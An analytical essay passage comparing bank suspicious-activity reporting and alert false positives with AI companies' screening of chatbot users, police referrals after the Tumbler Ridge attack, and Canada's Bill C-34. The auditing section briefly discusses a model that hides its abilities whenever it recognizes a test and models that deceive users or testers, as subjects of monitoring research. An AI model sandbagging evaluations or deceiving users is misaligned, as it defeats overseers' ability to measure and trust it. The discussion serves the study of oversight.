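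The common claim that 98 percent or more of alerts are false positives has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. Jensen and Iosifidis say only that the share "can be" over 98 percent, and cite an earlier work. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Money Laundering Risks in the Banking System* (2023), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, says that it "is believed to be" above 98 percent. Global Anticorruption Blog's *ML for AML* gives an estimate of 99 percent. None of the three measured it. The figure is plausible for some lines of business, but higher than the 80 to 90 percent that Redhead's interviewees most often quoted.

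All of these figures describe what analysts decided, not what customers did. Analysts can clear a criminal or report an innocent customer. The analyst in Ohio, for example, might have wrongly accepted that a landlord had paid cash for three house clearances and closed the alert. Suppose a bank reports 4 of every 100 alerts. Perhaps only two of those four customers are criminals, while three more criminals are among the 96 whom the analysts cleared. The software's precision would then be 5 percent, although the bank would calculate 4 percent. If the analysts had made different errors, the true figure could be 1 percent or 10 percent with the same bank records.

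Some analysts also have little time to review alerts properly. Large banks often staff the first level of review with recent graduates in cheaper countries. A former analyst compared the work to "drinking from a fire hose" and said managers cared mainly about volume. Redhead adds that reviewers can become less sensitive to risk as the work becomes routine. According to one vendor's specialist, handling an alert typically accounts for over 90 percent of its cost, so most of the money is spent on staff reviewing innocent customers.

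### What machine learning changes

With machine learning, a bank no longer has to write every rule by hand. In supervised learning, staff give the software past cases with the right answer for each, and the software adjusts itself until it can predict the answers. In unsupervised learning, the software groups similar customers or transactions without being given any answers, and staff then look at any group that seems odd.

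Banks have mostly added supervised learning to the rules they already had. For example, a bank might collect two years of alerts, label each one "reported" or "dismissed," and train a model to predict the label from the customer's history and the transaction details. When the Ohio rule triggers again, the model scores the new alert by comparing it with the old ones. Analysts read the highest-scoring alerts first, and some banks let the software close the lowest-scoring ones. Banks also use supervised learning to sort customers into segments and to test thresholds.

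The people Redhead interviewed, some of whom sold such systems, said this could cut false positives by 40 to 50 percent. That would save a lot of work, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. If 900 of every 1,000 alerts were false and a bank eliminated half of the false ones without losing any real ones, 450 of the remaining 550, or 82 percent, would be false.

United Overseas Bank in Singapore reported results in the same range from a pilot described in the Cambridge chapter. Machine learning raised true positives in transaction monitoring by 5 percent and cut false positives by 40 percent. A bank that started with 50 true and 950 false positives would end up with about 52 and 570, so the share of alerts that were true positives would rise from 5 percent to about 8 percent. "True" presumably means that the bank's staff agreed with the alert, since they could seldom have known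 who was guilty.

Rules-based systems can also do well. A head of monitoring at a European bank told Redhead that over 30 percent of alerts from its rules-based system, which staff retuned regularly, led to reports. Other compliance officials doubted that a large international bank could match that rate. Still, if better tuning can improve rules this much, comparing machine learning with badly tuned rules will make machine learning look better than it is.

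Supervised learning is best at recognizing simple patterns that analysts have seen before. Unsupervised learning might find new ones, but someone still has to work out whether an unusual group of customers is suspicious. One specialist warned that unsupervised learning could produce "a whole new batch of False Positives."

A bank also has to explain its system to regulators. A rule gives a reason for each alert, such as three deposits just under $10,000, while a complex model may give only a score. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) argues that tools for explaining such models typically only approximate how the model reached its result. Regulators generally expect a system to give the same result from the same data and to use logic they can check. Many unsupervised methods struggle to meet these requirements. Regulators also expect a bank to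 keep its old system running while it tests the new one, so the bank pays for both. In 2020 Redhead found that machine learning had at best paid for itself, and more often raised costs in the short term.

These results predate the language models of 2025 and 2026, which can read an account history and draft a case note in seconds. Clearing innocent customers may therefore cost banks much less now, but the banks would still not know which of their past customers had been laundering money.

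### Why the models have so little to learn from

An email spam filter can learn quickly because users constantly correct it. Banks get similar corrections about fraud, because customers call about payments they don't recognize, and they can confirm whether a customer is on a sanctions list. They get much less feedback about money laundering, which has no direct victim to call the bank. As one investigator told Redhead, "launderers don't leave a calling card." The authorities also rarely tell banks which reports were useful.

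Banks therefore train their models on their own analysts' past decisions. If hurried analysts dismissed alerts about moving companies, the model will learn to give moving companies low scores. Analysts may then never open those files, which makes the bank even less likely to discover the mistake. The model could still appear accurate, because the bank measures accuracy by how often the model agrees with the analysts.

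The training data also lack judgments on most transactions, because analysts have reviewed only those that some rule flagged. People who train a model on all transactions usually label the unreviewed ones "innocent," even though some are crimes that the rules missed.

Academic researchers have the same trouble. Jensen and Iosifidis describe a study by Badal-Valero and colleagues of 335 suppliers to a company on trial for money laundering. Investigators had labeled 23 suppliers as colluders, and the researchers treated the other 312 as innocent for training. But they hoped the model would "misclassify" any colluders among the 312, so some of its apparent false positives might have been real colluders. In another study, of Chilean firms that used false invoices, only 1,692 of 582,161 firms had labels. A third study, by Colladon and Remondi, used a label closer to the truth, which was whether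 each of 288 clients of an Italian finance company had a connection to a money laundering trial. But even trials reveal only the people the police caught, so a model trained on them learns to find careless launderers.

Even with perfect labels, there would be few examples of the worst crimes. Global Anticorruption Blog points out that models have trouble with rare events, and officials hiding stolen public money are rarer than ordinary launderers. With few examples, a model may rely on an irrelevant detail that the examples happen to share, such as the account holders' names. Researchers sometimes simulate launderers to fill the gap. In a Vietnamese study that Jensen and Iosifidis describe, Cao and Do added 25 simulated accounts to real bank data, and their method made some of the simulated accounts easy to identify, which shows that it can find launderers who behave as the researchers imagined.

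If banks shared data, a model would have more examples and could follow money from one bank to another, but privacy laws limit such sharing. Shared data still wouldn't supply the missing labels unless the police told the banks what they found.

### The same arithmetic for a chatbot

An AI company that screens its users has far more people to check than the bank does. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as OpenAI says it has, and one in a million of them is seriously planning to attack someone. That makes 1,200 dangerous users. Suppose also that the company's software is much better than the bank's, flagging 90 percent of the dangerous users and only one in a thousand of the others. All of these numbers except the 1.2 billion are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

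| | Bank | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1 million in a year | 1.2 billion in a week |
| Criminal or dangerous | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (*f*) | 2% | 0.1% |
| Rightly flagged | 800 | 1,080 |
| Wrongly flagged | 19,980 | About 1.2 million |
| Precision | 3.8% | 0.09% |

Only about one in 1,100 flagged users is dangerous. The chatbot company has slightly more people to find than the bank does, but it has to search among 1,200 times as many, and its better software doesn't make up for the difference.

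The errors also accumulate. If they fell at random each week, the screening system would wrongly flag about 5 percent of regular users, or 60 million people, at least once over a year. In practice, it would repeatedly flag the same people, such as crime novelists, history students and trauma nurses. The company could learn to recognize some of these people, but then a dangerous user might pretend to be a novelist.

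The company also has to decide what to look for, because its software will detect almost no cases of a danger it isn't set up to find. When some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company did not see how widespread the disturbing conversations were.

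Child sexual abuse material is easier to screen for than violent plans. An illegal image is itself the offense, so no one has to predict what the user will do next. OpenAI can use classifiers and blocklists built by specialist organizations, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. A single user can be the subject of several reports, so this is not a count of offenders.

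By contrast, OpenAI made just over 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is roughly one for every 300 child-safety reports, after adjusting for the different periods. The law requires the child-safety reports but leaves most police referrals to the company's discretion, which may explain part of the gap.

### Adding human reviewers

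*Helping people when they need it most* describes a small team at OpenAI that reads flagged conversations before the company refers anyone to the police. Reviewers can greatly improve precision, but only for the conversations they have time to read.

Suppose the imaginary company employs 50 reviewers, who each work 40 hours a week and spend five minutes on each flagged user. Together they can review 24,000 users a week. The software flags 1.2 million, so reviewing them all in a week would take about 2,500 people. If the 50 reviewers picked users at random, they would see only about 22 of the 1,080 dangerous users flagged.

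A more sensible company would raise the threshold until the software flagged only the 24,000 most alarming users. Suppose these included 360 of the 1,200 dangerous ones. The software's precision would be 1.5 percent, much better than before. Suppose also that the reviewers recognize 80 percent of the dangerous users they see and wrongly refer 1 percent of the innocent ones. They would send the police 288 dangerous people and 236 innocent ones each week.

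So 55 percent of referrals would be correct, which is high given that only one user in a million is dangerous. But the company would still miss 912 dangerous users a week, because nobody would read the chats of 840 of them and reviewers would misjudge the other 72. If tired reviewers referred 5 percent of the innocent users they reviewed instead of 1 percent, fewer than one in five referrals would be correct.

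The reviewers' accuracy may also depend on the software. Pavlidis and colleagues argue that when there are many alerts and the models are opaque, the software can largely determine human reviewers' decisions. A reviewer who has five minutes and sees a user rated "98 percent likely to be violent" may be reluctant to disagree. The company could test this by hiding the score from some reviewers and comparing their decisions with those of reviewers who see it.

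Reporting on OpenAI suggests that reading time is a constraint. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to trawl through millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. Sarah, who used to do such work, felt as though she read people's diaries for a living. Delay matters more here than in banking, because a SAR may still help a detective fourteen months later, but a warning about a planned attack has to arrive before the attack.

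The imaginary company would make about 6,800 referrals a quarter, more than 30 times as many as OpenAI made. Dangerous users may be much rarer than one in a million, OpenAI may refer only the clearest cases, or it may be missing most dangerous users. Outsiders can't tell which from the published total, and as Rijo notes, OpenAI gave no baseline for comparison. To judge the system, they would need to know at least how many users the software flagged, how many of those a person reviewed and how many of the referrals the police considered credible. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027, which could include these numbers.

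Even then, the company would have trouble learning from its referrals. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, he may have been harmless, or the visit may have stopped him. After an attack, the company can search for the attacker's chats, but this gives it only a few examples. Like a bank, it could easily end up training its software on its own reviewers' guesses.

### Testing a few models instead

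An auditor who tests AI models for dangerous abilities can examine each one for weeks. Suppose one model in ten can help a novice make a biological weapon, and a test detects 80 percent of such models while wrongly flagging 10 percent of safe ones. This false-positive rate is 100 times the chatbot company's, yet precision is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47 percent. With five models to test, the auditor would expect less than one alarm on average and could investigate any alarm thoroughly.

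The auditor can also run a second test. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent, 88 percent of the models that fail both are dangerous. The auditor shouldn't clear a model for passing only one, though, because the two tests together would then catch only 64 percent of dangerous models. The tests may also share a weakness. For example, a model that hides its abilities whenever it recognizes a test could pass both, and any later tests too. With so few models to check, false alarms are manageable, and the auditor should worry more about a dangerous model that passes.

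An auditor faces the same problem of scale when searching a model's records for rare misbehavior. Researchers at OpenAI have described using AI judges to look for faults in the company's models across millions of conversations, including faults that users apparently hadn't noticed. If a model tries to deceive users in one conversation in a million, and a judge wrongly flags one innocent conversation in a thousand, nearly all the flagged conversations will be innocent, as with the chatbot's users.

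But a flagged conversation is much easier to deal with than a flagged person. An auditor who wants to know whether a model ever deceives users may need only a few confirmed examples. The auditor can also rerun a flagged conversation with small changes to see whether the model deceives the user again, which a bank can't do with a customer. A false alarm wastes some of the auditor's time but doesn't lead the police to investigate an innocent person.

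Auditors can also create the labels that banks lack. They can train a model to misbehave in a known way, mix its conversations with ordinary ones and count how many of each the judge flags. That gives them a detection rate and a false-positive rate for this kind of misbehavior, although a model that accidentally learned to deceive may do so more subtly than one that researchers trained to deceive.

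## Why firms report too much, or too little

The bank in Ohio can't know whether the man with the van launders money, but it has to decide whether to report him. If the state punishes only missed crimes, a sensible bank will report people it barely suspects. If a firm would lose a valuable customer by reporting, it may not report even people it strongly suspects. Which happens depends on a few quantities that an economist can specify. AI companies now face versions of the same choice.

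### How heavier fines can ruin the reports

The economist Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built the first formal model of money laundering enforcement. He named it after the fable of the boy who raised so many false alarms that nobody came when the wolf did. The model has two players, a bank and a government agency, and a single transfer of money, which has some probability of being laundering. Events follow in order:

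1. The bank decides whether to examine the transfer, which costs money.
2. If it does, it gets a signal, either high (suspicious) or low. The signal is usually right but not always.
3. The bank decides whether to file a report, which also costs money.
4. The agency sees whether there is a report and decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the agency proves that the transfer was laundering and the bank had not reported it, the agency fines the bank.

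The agency never sees the signal. A short form can't convey everything a bank's staff know about a customer, so in the model a report is a yes or a no. Nobody can reconstruct the signal afterward either, so the agency can't distinguish an honest mistake from a warning that the bank ignored. It fines the bank in both cases, but never fines it for a needless report.

Takáts uses algebra, but the argument is easier to follow with made-up numbers. Suppose a bank handles 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are laundering, and its signal is right 90 percent of the time.

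| | Laundering | Legal | Share that is laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High signal | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Low signal | 10 | 810 | 1.2% |

If the bank reports only the high signals, the agency receives 180 reports, half of them correct, and learns that the other 820 transfers are almost certainly fine. The agency can't use the reports to tell which transfers are more suspicious if the bank reports all 1,000.

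The size of the fine determines which of these the bank does. Suppose a report costs $100 and the agency has a 2 percent chance of discovering the truth about a transfer the bank didn't report. When the signal is low, the bank's expected fine for staying silent is 1.2 percent of 2 percent of the full fine. Once the full fine exceeds about $410,000, the expected fine is more than the $100 cost of a report, so the bank does best by reporting everything, including the 820 transfers it considers innocent.

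A fine can also be too small. If examining a transfer costs $20, a bank facing a fine below about $21,000 saves money by not examining its transfers. The bank examines every transfer and reports just the suspicious ones only if the fine is between $21,000 and $410,000.

In the model, the agency investigates a transfer in proportion to the chance that it is laundering. When the bank reports selectively, a reported transfer is 41 times as likely to be laundering as an unreported one, so the agency investigates it 41 times as hard. It discovers the truth about 82 percent of the reported transfers and prosecutes 74 of the 100 launderers. When the bank reports everything, the agency spreads its effort evenly. It discovers the truth about 16 percent of transfers and prosecutes 16 launderers, the same number as if the bank had reported nothing.

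So as the fine increases, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "Information Laffer curve," after the curve economists use to show that very high tax rates can reduce revenue. In the 2011 version, published in a law and economics journal, Takáts concludes that "more reports can mean less information."

He suggests reducing the fines. He would also exempt banks with a good reporting record from fines for a period, which would give them less reason to file out of fear.

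His other, stranger remedy is to charge banks a fee for each report. The fine must be high enough to make the bank examine its transfers but low enough that the bank doesn't report them all, and sometimes no fine meets both conditions. If it cost $1,000 to examine a transfer instead of $20, it would take a fine of at least $566,000 to make the bank examine transfers, but the bank would start reporting everything at $410,000. With a fee of $50 per report, any fine between about $571,000 and $615,000 works. The government could return the money to the banks as a group, so that the fee changed their behavior without making the industry poorer. A fee would still penalize useful reports along with useless ones, and a politician might find it hard to defend charging a bank for informing on a drug trafficker.

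### A rule of thumb for banks and auditors

Real firms have many degrees of suspicion, not two. The following rule is only an illustration, but it captures the same logic. Let *p* be the probability that a case is criminal and *c* the cost of reporting it. Let *E* be the expected fine for staying silent about a real crime, which is the full fine multiplied by the chance that the authorities find out. The firm reports when

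*p* × *E* > *c*

or, put differently, when *p* is greater than *c* / *E*. If a report takes $200 of staff time and *E* is $20,000, the bank reports anyone who has more than a 1 percent chance of being a criminal. If the government then makes its fines ten times as large, the threshold drops to 0.1 percent. All the extra reports concern people whom the bank considers at least 99 percent likely to be innocent.

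An auditor has something else to lose. A client that dislikes a report may hire a different auditor next year. Let *V* be the future profit from the client and *r* the chance that a report drives the client away. The auditor reports when

*p* × *E* > *c* + *rV*

Here *p* is the probability that the client's AI model is dangerous. Suppose it costs the auditor $50,000 to document a danger, and the client is worth $10 million in future profit. A missed danger has a 10 percent chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost the auditor $100 million in lost business, so *E* is also $10 million. If the client would never leave, the auditor reports any model with more than a 0.5 percent chance of being dangerous. Each percentage point added to the chance of losing the client raises that threshold by one percentage point.

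Whether this is too much reporting or too little depends on what would be best for everyone. Suppose each report leads to a delay and an investigation that together cost $20 million, and a correct report prevents $400 million of harm. The public would then want a report on every model with at least a 5 percent chance of being dangerous.

| Chance that a report loses the client | Auditor reports when the chance of danger exceeds | Compared with the 5% ideal |
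|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% | Too many reports |
| 4.5% | 5% | About right |
| 20% | 20.5% | Too few |
| 60% | 60.5% | Far too few |
| 100% | No level | Silence even when certain |

With these numbers, the auditor switches from reporting too much to reporting too little once it sees more than a 4.5 percent chance of losing the client. Takáts recommends smaller fines because banks already report too much, but smaller fines could make underreporting by auditors worse. An auditor with a 20 percent chance of losing its client would need an expected penalty of $41 million, about four times as large, to report at the ideal level.

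Under the FRONTIER Act, both *V* and *E* could discourage an IVO from reporting problems. Only a handful of developers would have to retain an IVO, so an IVO that lost one client could lose a fifth of the market. The bill's broad immunity from lawsuits would keep *E* low, although an IVO could still lose its license. Because the IVO must send every report to the government, the pressure would affect what it wrote in those reports, much as some consultants have softened their findings about banks.

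### Testing the theory on banks

Takáts compared his model with American figures from 1996 to 2004. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. FinCEN's fines for failing to file SARs rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. Annual SAR filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s, then by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. But federal money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. FinCEN complained in 2005 that institutions seemed to be filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious."

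All this fits the model, but it also fits other explanations. Federal investigators moved to terrorism cases after September 2001, which could have reduced laundering prosecutions regardless of what the banks filed. Takáts counted only cases in which laundering was the most serious charge, so a drug case that began with a SAR might not be counted. He also had to assume, from rough estimates of the underground economy, that the amount of laundering stayed about the same.

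*How to Dodge Drowning in Data?*, a 2009 paper by Brigitte Unger and Frans van Waarden, offers a somewhat better test by comparing the United States with the Netherlands. Both countries had moved away from fixed reporting rules and toward letting firms judge the risk themselves, partly to get fewer and better reports. The number of reports rose and their quality fell in the United States, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands.

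Unger and van Waarden attributed the difference to legal culture. American regulators and prosecutors tend to settle disputes with banks through formal penalties, so a bank that used its judgment and guessed wrong had a lot to fear. Dutch regulators preferred to talk problems over with the banks. Under the rule above, a Dutch bank had the same freedom to judge as an American one but a much smaller *E*. The two countries differ in many other ways, though, and the Dutch approach later hardened. ING paid €775 million in 2018 to settle a case over its failure to prevent money laundering, and ABN AMRO paid €480 million in 2021.

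In 2019, the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms for England and Wales, reviewed the British system and examined a sample of SARs. It found defensive filing and many poor-quality reports. It blamed these partly on the threat of prosecution, faced by individual employees as well as their firms, and partly on confusion about what "suspicion" means. For an employee who might go to prison for failing to report, *E* is far larger than any fine would suggest, because the firm can't take that punishment on the employee's behalf.

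The commission recommended keeping suspicion as the threshold and having the government issue formal guidance on what the word means, along with better forms for different kinds of report. It did not recommend weaker penalties or a fee. Clearer guidance could reduce needless reports even if the penalties stayed the same, because a firm that knows when it can safely not report has less reason to file just to protect itself.

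### When banks look away

A rising number of SARs may also mean that banks are attracting more criminals. Gao, Pacelli and colleagues argue in *Dirty Money* that this happens when banks need the business. In their model, a strict bank runs less risk of a fine but scares off customers who have something to hide, and loses the revenue they would have brought. A struggling bank values that revenue more, so it chooses a laxer policy. Criminals notice the laxer policy and move their money to that bank.

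A lax bank could file more or fewer SARs than a strict one, because it reports a smaller share of its criminal customers but has more of them. Gao and colleagues compared changes in SAR filings across American counties in the same state and year. Banks filed fewer SARs in counties where a few banks dominated deposits and so faced less competition. A one-standard-deviation increase in this concentration was associated with 11 to 16 percent fewer SARs. Counties whose banks were more profitable or had more capital also had fewer.

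Those counties might simply have had less crime, so the researchers controlled for reports from casinos and money transmitters, which should reflect local crime but not the profits of local banks. The result held. They also used the shale gas boom, when landowners deposited their windfalls at banks that happened to have branches near the gas fields. The deposits made those banks richer for reasons unrelated to money laundering, and SAR filings fell in counties far from the gas where the same banks had branches.

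Banks that filed more suspicious activity reports were more likely to incur a violation later. Gao and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that banks file mainly to protect themselves. If that were the only reason for filing, they reason, a bank's filings would not predict whether it later broke the rules.

That last test is weaker than the others because defensive filing could produce the same pattern. A bank that knows it has a problem has the best reason to file defensively. The researchers also can't observe how strict a bank is, so they infer it from a statistical model. But their main finding fits the rule for auditors well, because a bank that might lose a profitable customer also has an *rV* to consider. The same bank might report ordinary depositors at the slightest doubt, since they bring in little money, and find innocent explanations for a rich customer's activity.

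The study also undermines the common practice of judging reporting systems by the number of reports firms file. If that number can rise because firms are more frightened or because they have more criminal customers, the number alone doesn't show whether reporting has improved.

### An attempt to discourage needless filing

On October 9, 2025, FinCEN and the federal bank supervisors published answers to common questions about SARs to reduce filings that help nobody. The agencies confirmed that a bank need not file a SAR merely because a customer deals in cash amounts close to $10,000. The bank must have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the cash report. The Ohio moving company's three deposits would therefore not require a SAR by themselves, though the officer could still cite the three branches and the sudden wire abroad as grounds for suspicion.

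The agencies also said that a bank doesn't have to separately review a customer after each SAR to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. Many banks had been doing this on a fixed schedule and filing again each time. The agencies added that no rule requires a bank to document a decision *not* to file, and that a short note would usually be enough for banks that wanted a record anyway.

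Requiring banks to document decisions not to file may push them to report too much. If justifying such a decision takes an analyst as long as filing, then filing takes no extra work, and even a tiny expected fine for not filing is enough to make the bank file on every doubtful case. If not filing requires no paperwork, the bank has to weigh the work of filing against the expected fine.

However, the guidance did not change the fines for missing a real launderer, which are the main cause of over-reporting in Takáts's model. A cautious bank may keep writing long memos in case an examiner asks for them. FinCEN's filing total for fiscal year 2025 can't show whether the guidance worked, because the guidance came out nine days after that year ended.

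### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violence. A person reviewed the account, and the company banned it but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 before dying by suicide, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

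OpenAI's vice president for global policy, Ann O'Leary, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister later that month. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had seen no "credible and imminent planning," so the case fell below the company's threshold for contacting the police. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

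According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria before the killings, though people often describe the change as a response to them. O'Leary wrote that the company had begun working with mental health and law enforcement experts "several months ago," and that a user no longer had to mention the target, the means and the timing of an attack before it would consider a referral. Under the newer criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. After the killings, the company promised to strengthen the criteria further, set up direct contacts with the Canadian police and periodically reassess the thresholds of its detection software.

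OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) gave more detail about how staff review flagged users. Reviewers look for patterns in a user's behavior over time and pass the most worrying cases to a more thorough investigation, which uses structured criteria and sometimes outside experts. Banned users can appeal.

Outsiders can't easily judge whether the reviewers made a mistake in June 2025. They would need to know what the attacker wrote and how many other users wrote similar things but never hurt anyone. If OpenAI banned 1,000 people that year for equally disturbing chats, a police-reporting threshold low enough to include the attacker would also have included the other 999. Nobody can be sure that a police visit eight months earlier would have prevented the attack.

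In mid-2025 an AI company risked little by staying silent about a violent user. Silence now looks much riskier. In September 2026 British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company would not give the province the attacker's chats. Even if OpenAI wins, every AI company will have seen that failing to report a future killer can bring years of litigation and terrible publicity. That raises *E* in the rule above, so the threshold for a referral should fall.

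### What 200 referrals can and can't show

OpenAI made 200-odd police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or at least two a day, so referring users to the police has become routine for the company. It also seems to start more of these exchanges than the police do. OpenAI reported only 28 emergency government requests for users' data in the first half of the year, although the periods differ.

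OpenAI has published no number for any earlier quarter, so the figure does not show whether referrals have increased. They have risen tenfold if it made 20 in the summer of 2025, but hardly changed if it made 180. Even a known increase could have several causes, including more users, more sensitive software or reviewers who were afraid of missing the next attacker.

It also doesn't show how many referrals were right. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which countries' police it had contacted or how many referrals led to arrests. The company said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and gave links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other was about a farmer in Brazil whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had alerted the FBI, which told Brazil's justice ministry.

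The farmer spent 54 days in custody and left on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around June 20, so OpenAI's example of success came from a referral it made before the quarter covered by its report. The case is still far from settled. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and complains that OpenAI gave investigators the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. A threat can look different if the chatbot was encouraging it, or if the user and the chatbot were writing a story.

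The first of OpenAI's planned safety reports will cover only July to December 2026. Outsiders still won't be able to compare its referrals before and after the Tumbler Ridge killings unless the company adds older figures. OpenAI has not promised to publish referral counts by country.

### Two referrals by Anthropic

Anthropic's known referrals are too few to show a trend, but they give some idea of what reviewers have to decide. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) collects press accounts of two cases.

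On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a man told Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic banned him and contacted the San Francisco police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking. The police had not arrested him when the paper published its story in early September.

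Six weeks after those messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, staff read them and the company alerted the police. They arrested her, and she now faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

Most people would probably want the police to know about both threats. But Anthropic has not published the threshold it applied, and Brinsa points out that outsiders can't see what happens to conversations that fall below it. The two cases became public because of a police report and an arrest. Newspapers would be much less likely to learn of a referral that led nowhere or a threat that Anthropic decided to ignore.

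In the San Francisco case, the company had an unusually strong reason to report because its own staff were the alleged targets, but it still took more than three days to do so. A weekend, a long debate or a slow queue might explain the delay, and each would need a different fix.

### The duty that Canada left out

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act*, on June 10, 2026, four months after the killings. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission to regulate social media and AI chatbots. It would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content or behave harmfully, and to have emergency measures for users in crisis.

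If a user expressed an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone else, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service with a person available to talk. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a response to Tumbler Ridge. The banking rule is nearly the opposite, because a bank must not let a customer know about a SAR. A Canadian chatbot would immediately show a would-be attacker that it had noticed the threat. That might calm some people, but others might switch to a different chatbot or stop mentioning their plans.

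The bill would not require the company to tell the police. Each company would instead have to publish a digital safety plan that describes any procedure it has for contacting the police about serious risks and gives data on how often it does so, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34*. These data would supply the missing baseline for OpenAI's referrals, at least from the first plan onward.

Sharma called the bill "a promising step" but said it fell short of the British Columbia government's request for a clear national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence.

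Whether such a threshold would produce defensive filing depends on how Parliament wrote it. A duty to report whenever a company had "reason to suspect" violence, with heavy fines for failing to report and none for reporting too much, would copy the rule that floods FinCEN with reports. A narrow duty might discourage defensive filing. If the law required a report only when a user named a victim and claimed to have a weapon, and protected companies that didn't report in other cases, a nervous company would know when it could safely not report. But such a law would miss users like the Tumbler Ridge attacker if they never spelled out their plans.

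Critics fear that even the current bill will lead to too many reports. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that vague duties and large penalties would push AI companies to monitor their users more closely and disclose more conversations to the police. The penalties can reach C$10 million or 3 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But the bill imposes them for poor safeguards rather than for failing to call the police, and a company that took reasonable care would have a defense. The fear is more plausible if companies come to believe that the commission will treat many referrals as proof of care.

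Parliament could still add a reporting duty. By early December, the House of Commons committee studying the bill had one day of public testimony left and expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The responsible minister, Marc Miller, has said he is open to changes, and his party has enough votes to decide which amendments pass.

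### When a missed case could be a catastrophe

Many people would accept a lot of needless reports to avoid missing one massacre, or one AI model that could help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They can be right. If investigating a report costs $50,000 and a correct report prevents $10 billion of harm, any report with more than a 1 in 200,000 chance of being correct is worth investigating.

Takáts's model is consistent with this. Extra reports become a problem when the agency has more than it can investigate and can't tell which are serious. Suppose it can properly investigate 20 reports a year. Developers send it 20, of which five describe real dangers, and it finds all five. Then a new law frightens the developers into sending 400 reports, of which six describe real dangers. If the agency has to pick 20 at random, it will find an average of 0.3 real dangers a year, down from five, even though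 the developers disclosed one more.

Takáts argues that the fine for failing to report should be lower when the possible harm is greater. An agency investigates harder when it fears a worse crime, which makes it more likely to catch a bank that failed to report. In the earlier example, if laundering became 20 percent more harmful, the agency would investigate 20 percent harder, and the bank would start reporting everything at a fine of about $342,000 instead of $410,000. He therefore thinks Congress may have made a mistake when it raised fines after the attacks of September 2001.

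That argument depends on the agency being able to find crimes that nobody reported. Police can come across a launderer while investigating a drug gang. But a government office may have almost no chance of learning that a model in a developer's data center deceived its testers unless the developer reports it. If the chance of discovery is close to zero, even a very large fine gives the developer little reason to report, and a smaller one would give it even less. Heavy penalties for concealing a known incident are therefore easier to justify in AI than in banking.

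More detailed reports would also help. In the model, a report is only a yes or a no, but a developer could state how likely it thinks the danger is and attach the evidence. The agency could then start with the most alarming of the 400 reports, and the others would do little harm. This works only if developers rate the danger honestly. If the government punished developers for giving a low rating to something that later proved dangerous, they would soon give every report the highest rating.

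A low threshold for incident reports would do little harm if there were few enough for officials to read them all. Lowering the threshold for police referrals does much more harm, because armed officers will come to some users' homes over a joke or a short story. It may also reduce safety. If people expect the police to read what they tell a chatbot, some who are thinking about violence will stop confiding in it, and it will have no chance to persuade them to call a crisis line.

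## What happens to reports after they are filed

The Ohio bank's SAR went into an archive that passed 47 million reports in its first 30 years, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Probably nobody at FinCEN read it. The agency's staff grew by only about 70 percent between 2001 and 2020, while banks' SARs quadrupled after 2003. Brookings calculated that each employee would have had about 4,000 bank SARs a year to investigate. FinCEN mostly keeps the reports for other agencies to search.

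### How an investigator finds a report

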